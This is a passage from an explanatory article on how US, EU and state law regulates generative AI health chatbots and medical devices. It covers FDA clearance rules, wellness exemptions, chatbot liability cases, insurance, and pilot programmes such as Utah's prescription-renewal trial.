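Something similar happened outside medicine in 2023, when the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave released a recipe generator that suggested meals from the ingredients a customer typed in. When people entered cleaning products, it produced a recipe for a drink that would have given off toxic gas. The chain kept the generator, said it would improve the controls, and pointed out that the terms of use required customers to be over 18 and to use their own judgement.

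That same year, Amazon removed several mushroom foraging guides after journalists and mycologists warned that a language model had probably written them. A wrong description in such a book can kill a reader. The evidence of authorship came partly from detection software, which makes mistakes, so the books' origin is uncertain. The removal affected only those books, and anyone could still ask a chatbot which mushrooms were safe to eat.

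Tessa may have fared worse than the others because it had a single purpose and a single group of users, and its advice could directly harm them. Google's summaries and the recipe generator are useful to many people for harmless purposes, so their owners have a strong reason to fix them.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

By the US government's account, unreliability has not kept these tools from the public. The FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August 2026. A spokesperson for its parent department then told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, and that none used generative AI.

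UpDoc's diabetes app appears to be a counterexample. Adults with type 2 diabetes report their blood sugar to the app by voice or text, and it tells them how much insulin to take. In June 2026 the company announced FDA clearance for what it described as the first medical software with a patient-facing large language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). The FDA had granted the clearance on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026).

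The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for the app mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model. The app is available only by prescription. A clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, and the rule for adjusting them, and the software applies that rule. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a fixed algorithm calculates the dose and the language model handles only the conversation. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA calls a device generative only when the model produces the medical output, but the agency has not explained its count.

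This design removes the most obvious danger, an invented dose, but a model that recorded a spoken reading of 115 as 150 would still give a correct formula the wrong number. The FDA's summary describes usability studies and software testing, and marks clinical studies as "not applicable". The agency cleared the app because it was substantially equivalent to an older insulin program, the usual test for this type of submission.

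Companies have held back other generative devices, but it is hard to say how many because there is little record of unreleased products. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises device makers, told MedTech Dive that most of them are keeping to uses the FDA doesn't regulate, such as administrative work, until the agency clarifies its requirements. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. The immediate obstacle is uncertainty about the rules, but inaccuracy contributes to it because neither the companies nor the FDA has settled on a way to test a system that can produce almost any answer.

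The discussion paper doesn't settle it either. The FDA proposes to judge risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. It also suggests assessing competence somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance, and that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Some such exchange may be hard to avoid, because it takes so many cases to demonstrate a very low error rate in advance.

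By the time comments closed in October, the agency had received hundreds, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

### How a stated purpose keeps a chatbot outside the rules

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The maker's intention matters more than how customers use the product. The law firm Mintz (2023) concluded that a company could know people were using its chatbot for medical advice and still escape device regulation, as long as it did not promote or encourage that use. The words "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" are therefore very important to OpenAI.

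Congress has also excluded some software for professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions, and a program must meet all of them. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work with ordinary medical information, make recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional check the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software. A program meant for urgent decisions fails the last condition because the professional has no time to check.

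The 2026 version is more lenient than the one it replaced. If only one option is clinically appropriate, a program may now recommend just that one without the FDA enforcing the device rules against it. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that such a program still fails the legal test, so the FDA could later decide to enforce them. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety.

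None of this covers software that advises patients. The FDA states outright that software making recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. The legal position of a warning about aspirin and ibuprofen therefore depends on who receives it and what the product is for:

| Product that gives the warning | Position under US device rules |
|---|---|
| Alert for a pharmacist, who can check the reasons for it | Not a device |
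| App made to advise patients about their medicines | A device, although the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules if the risk is low |
| General chatbot that its maker does not promote for medical use | Treated as outside the rules |

The FDA does not review the pharmacist's alert or the general chatbot in advance, although only the pharmacist, not the chatbot's user, is likely to catch a mistake. A company faces the most scrutiny when it builds an app specifically for patients and says so.

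Software can also reach the public under the FDA's policy on "general wellness" products. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains that low-risk software for a healthy lifestyle is not a device if it has no connection to disease. If the software relates healthy habits to a lower risk of a chronic disease, the FDA does not enforce the device requirements. In January 2026, the agency extended this policy to many products that estimate blood pressure or blood sugar without piercing the skin, as long as their makers avoid medical claims.

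Gonzalez and Newberger point out that a wellness product may suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is out of range, but may not call the reading abnormal. This condition is meant to stop wellness products from making diagnoses, but it has the odd effect of requiring them to leave out the reason for their advice.

Whether ChatGPT Health belongs outside the device rules is open to dispute. The Petrie-Flom Center (2026), a health law centre at Harvard, stresses that any product meeting the statutory definition comes under the FDA's jurisdiction, and that the FDA can consider a product's other functions when assessing the medical one. On that reading, a general disclaimer might not exempt a service that invites people to upload blood tests and then interprets them. By contrast, Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, argues that mental health chatbots are wellness products because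 they do not claim to diagnose or treat anyone, whereas apps sold as treatments for depression rightly face a higher standard.

Petrie-Flom's argument seems stronger for products that read medical records, and *Reason*'s seems stronger for a general chatbot that happens to be asked about sadness. The disagreement has no practical effect for now, since the FDA has not acted against either kind of product.

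### Europe and the American states

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must include the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The Act gives no minimum figure, so developers, assessors or standards bodies have to decide what is appropriate for each purpose.

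The rule does not apply yet because amendments that came into force in July 2026 postponed it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027. AI built into products that already have their own safety laws must comply from 2 August 2028, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists medical devices among these products. Cooley says the deadline for stand-alone systems was delayed mainly because technical standards were late. Those standards would define "appropriate" in terms a company can test.

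In the EU, too, whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on its stated purpose. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* explains that a general tool such as ChatGPT does not become one merely because it can answer medical questions or because somebody uses it that way. The AI Act imposes separate duties on makers of general-purpose models, including documentation, but sets no minimum accuracy for health answers.

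Several American states have gone further on therapy. An Illinois law of August 2025 prohibits companies from offering therapy through AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative and supporting tasks, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapy with clients. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. Nevada prohibits companies from presenting an AI system as able to provide mental health care. Utah's lighter rules require mental health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and prohibit their owners from selling users' health information.

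These laws are only partly about accuracy. Illinois's law would prohibit even an AI therapist that never made a mistake. When it passed, the state's regulator said it would protect patients from unqualified products and protect the jobs of qualified professionals. Utah's rules mainly concern honesty and privacy.

The Illinois ban did keep one tool from the public. The developer of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, blocked new users in the state and complained that the law had banned products like its own while leaving general chatbots free to cause harm. The company has an interest in saying so, but a person in Illinois who can't get Ash can still describe the same problem to ChatGPT.

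### Who pays for a wrong answer

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a dispute over advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

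The tribunal rejected this argument. It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer has no reason to trust one page over another. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The case has less legal weight than its fame suggests. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the tribunal did not establish whether the chatbot used a generative model. The conversation took place in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Moffatt could also prove exactly what the chatbot wrote and what it cost him, which is seldom possible when someone follows bad health advice. Still, a business that offers customers a chatbot can't count on escaping liability just because the right answer was elsewhere on its site.

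The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers worry most that a single fault in a widely used model could lead to thousands of claims at once, because ordinary insurance relies on most customers not having accidents at the same time.

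Other insurers see a market in chatbot errors, and in 2025 some at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from them through a company called Armilla. The policy pays when a tool performs worse than it did in an initial assessment, so it does not cover the error rate the buyer already knew about.

Exclusions probably matter less to OpenAI than to a clinic or small firm that wants a chatbot on its website and couldn't afford a large claim. For doctors, the question is who is responsible when they follow a device's advice. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors are lobbying the FDA to put responsibility for safety and performance on the companies that make the tools, which are best placed to evaluate them.

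### Permission to experiment

Some authorities have let generative tools into medical care before anyone has proved them safe, with restrictions that reflect their unreliability. In January 2026 Utah announced a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The state waived some of its rules to allow this. The system can renew about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions, for a $4 fee. It can't start a patient on a new drug, and the list excludes controlled painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections.

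Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a dangerous error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 per cent. That is reasonable evidence for a first stage, but it cannot show that the rate is as low as one in 100,000. Doctronic also told the state that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2 per cent of 500 urgent care cases. That figure is the company's own and measures a different task from renewing prescriptions.

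Doctronic also obtained malpractice insurance for the system. So liability need not prevent the use of medical AI if the task is narrow enough for an insurer to price the risk.

The FDA has a comparable national scheme, TEMPO, that lets companies supply devices to patients in a Medicare programme without prior authorisation while they collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice, overseen by a clinician, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. The exemption applies only within that programme, and the FDA's *TEMPO Digital Health Devices Pilot* shows that the agency expects companies to apply for authorisation eventually. The FDA had authorised no AI device for mental health when Steptoe reviewed the field in 2026, so Limbic's patients are receiving a kind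 of treatment it has never authorised.

### Tighter limits or wider access

People who want tighter limits argue that the law should treat a tool according to what it does rather than what its maker says it is for. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, an organisation for young adults with chronic illness, wants more oversight of chatbots regardless of how companies market them. In discussions reported in *Managing vulnerability*, participants described the "wellness" label as a loophole that lets developers avoid liability when users are harmed.

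The incentives support this argument. Under the present rules, a developer has to pay for testing and approval if it makes a careful tool for patients and states its purpose, but not if it offers a broader, less predictable tool and disclaims any medical purpose. Woebot closed partly because of that cost. Rules meant to protect patients from unreliable tools can therefore steer them towards the less reliable ones.

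The case against tighter limits is that many people have no other source of care. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that about seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT were outside normal clinic hours. It also counted nearly 600,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than half an hour's drive from a hospital. According to MedTech Dive, Limbic presents its telephone therapy as a response to a shortage of therapists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly designed rules could delay useful tools, including some that would bring care to underserved communities. OpenAI and Limbic have a direct commercial interest in this argument, and the Chamber has one through its members. But the participants in *Managing vulnerability*, who wanted stricter classification, also recognised that cost,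 distance and stigma keep some young people from human care.

Those figures show that people want help, but not that they get it. Someone who asks at midnight about a child's fever might avoid a needless trip to hospital or put off a necessary one. If current chatbots improve laypeople's choices no more than those in the Oxford study did, the public would lose less from a ban on health answers than OpenAI's numbers suggest, but if they do help, the loss could be great. The Nairobi clinics offer better evidence for access, but clinicians, not patients, used the tool there.

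A ban would in any case be hard to apply to a general chatbot, which can't easily tell a question about a sore back from one about furniture. Requirements for particular situations look more practical. A regulator could require companies whose chatbots have millions of users to make sure the chatbots recognise textbook emergencies and show crisis information whenever someone describes a plan for suicide. The companies could also have to report serious injuries they learn of. These duties would apply whatever the product's stated purpose, and a person with no doctor could still ask about ibuprofen.

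The FDA's two proposed scales could help decide which situations need such rules. But Covington points out that the discussion paper leaves open which generative tools count as devices. Unless the FDA or Congress settles that question, the new framework could apply in full to an insulin app with a fixed dosing formula and not at all to the chatbot that a diabetic consults when the app is confusing.
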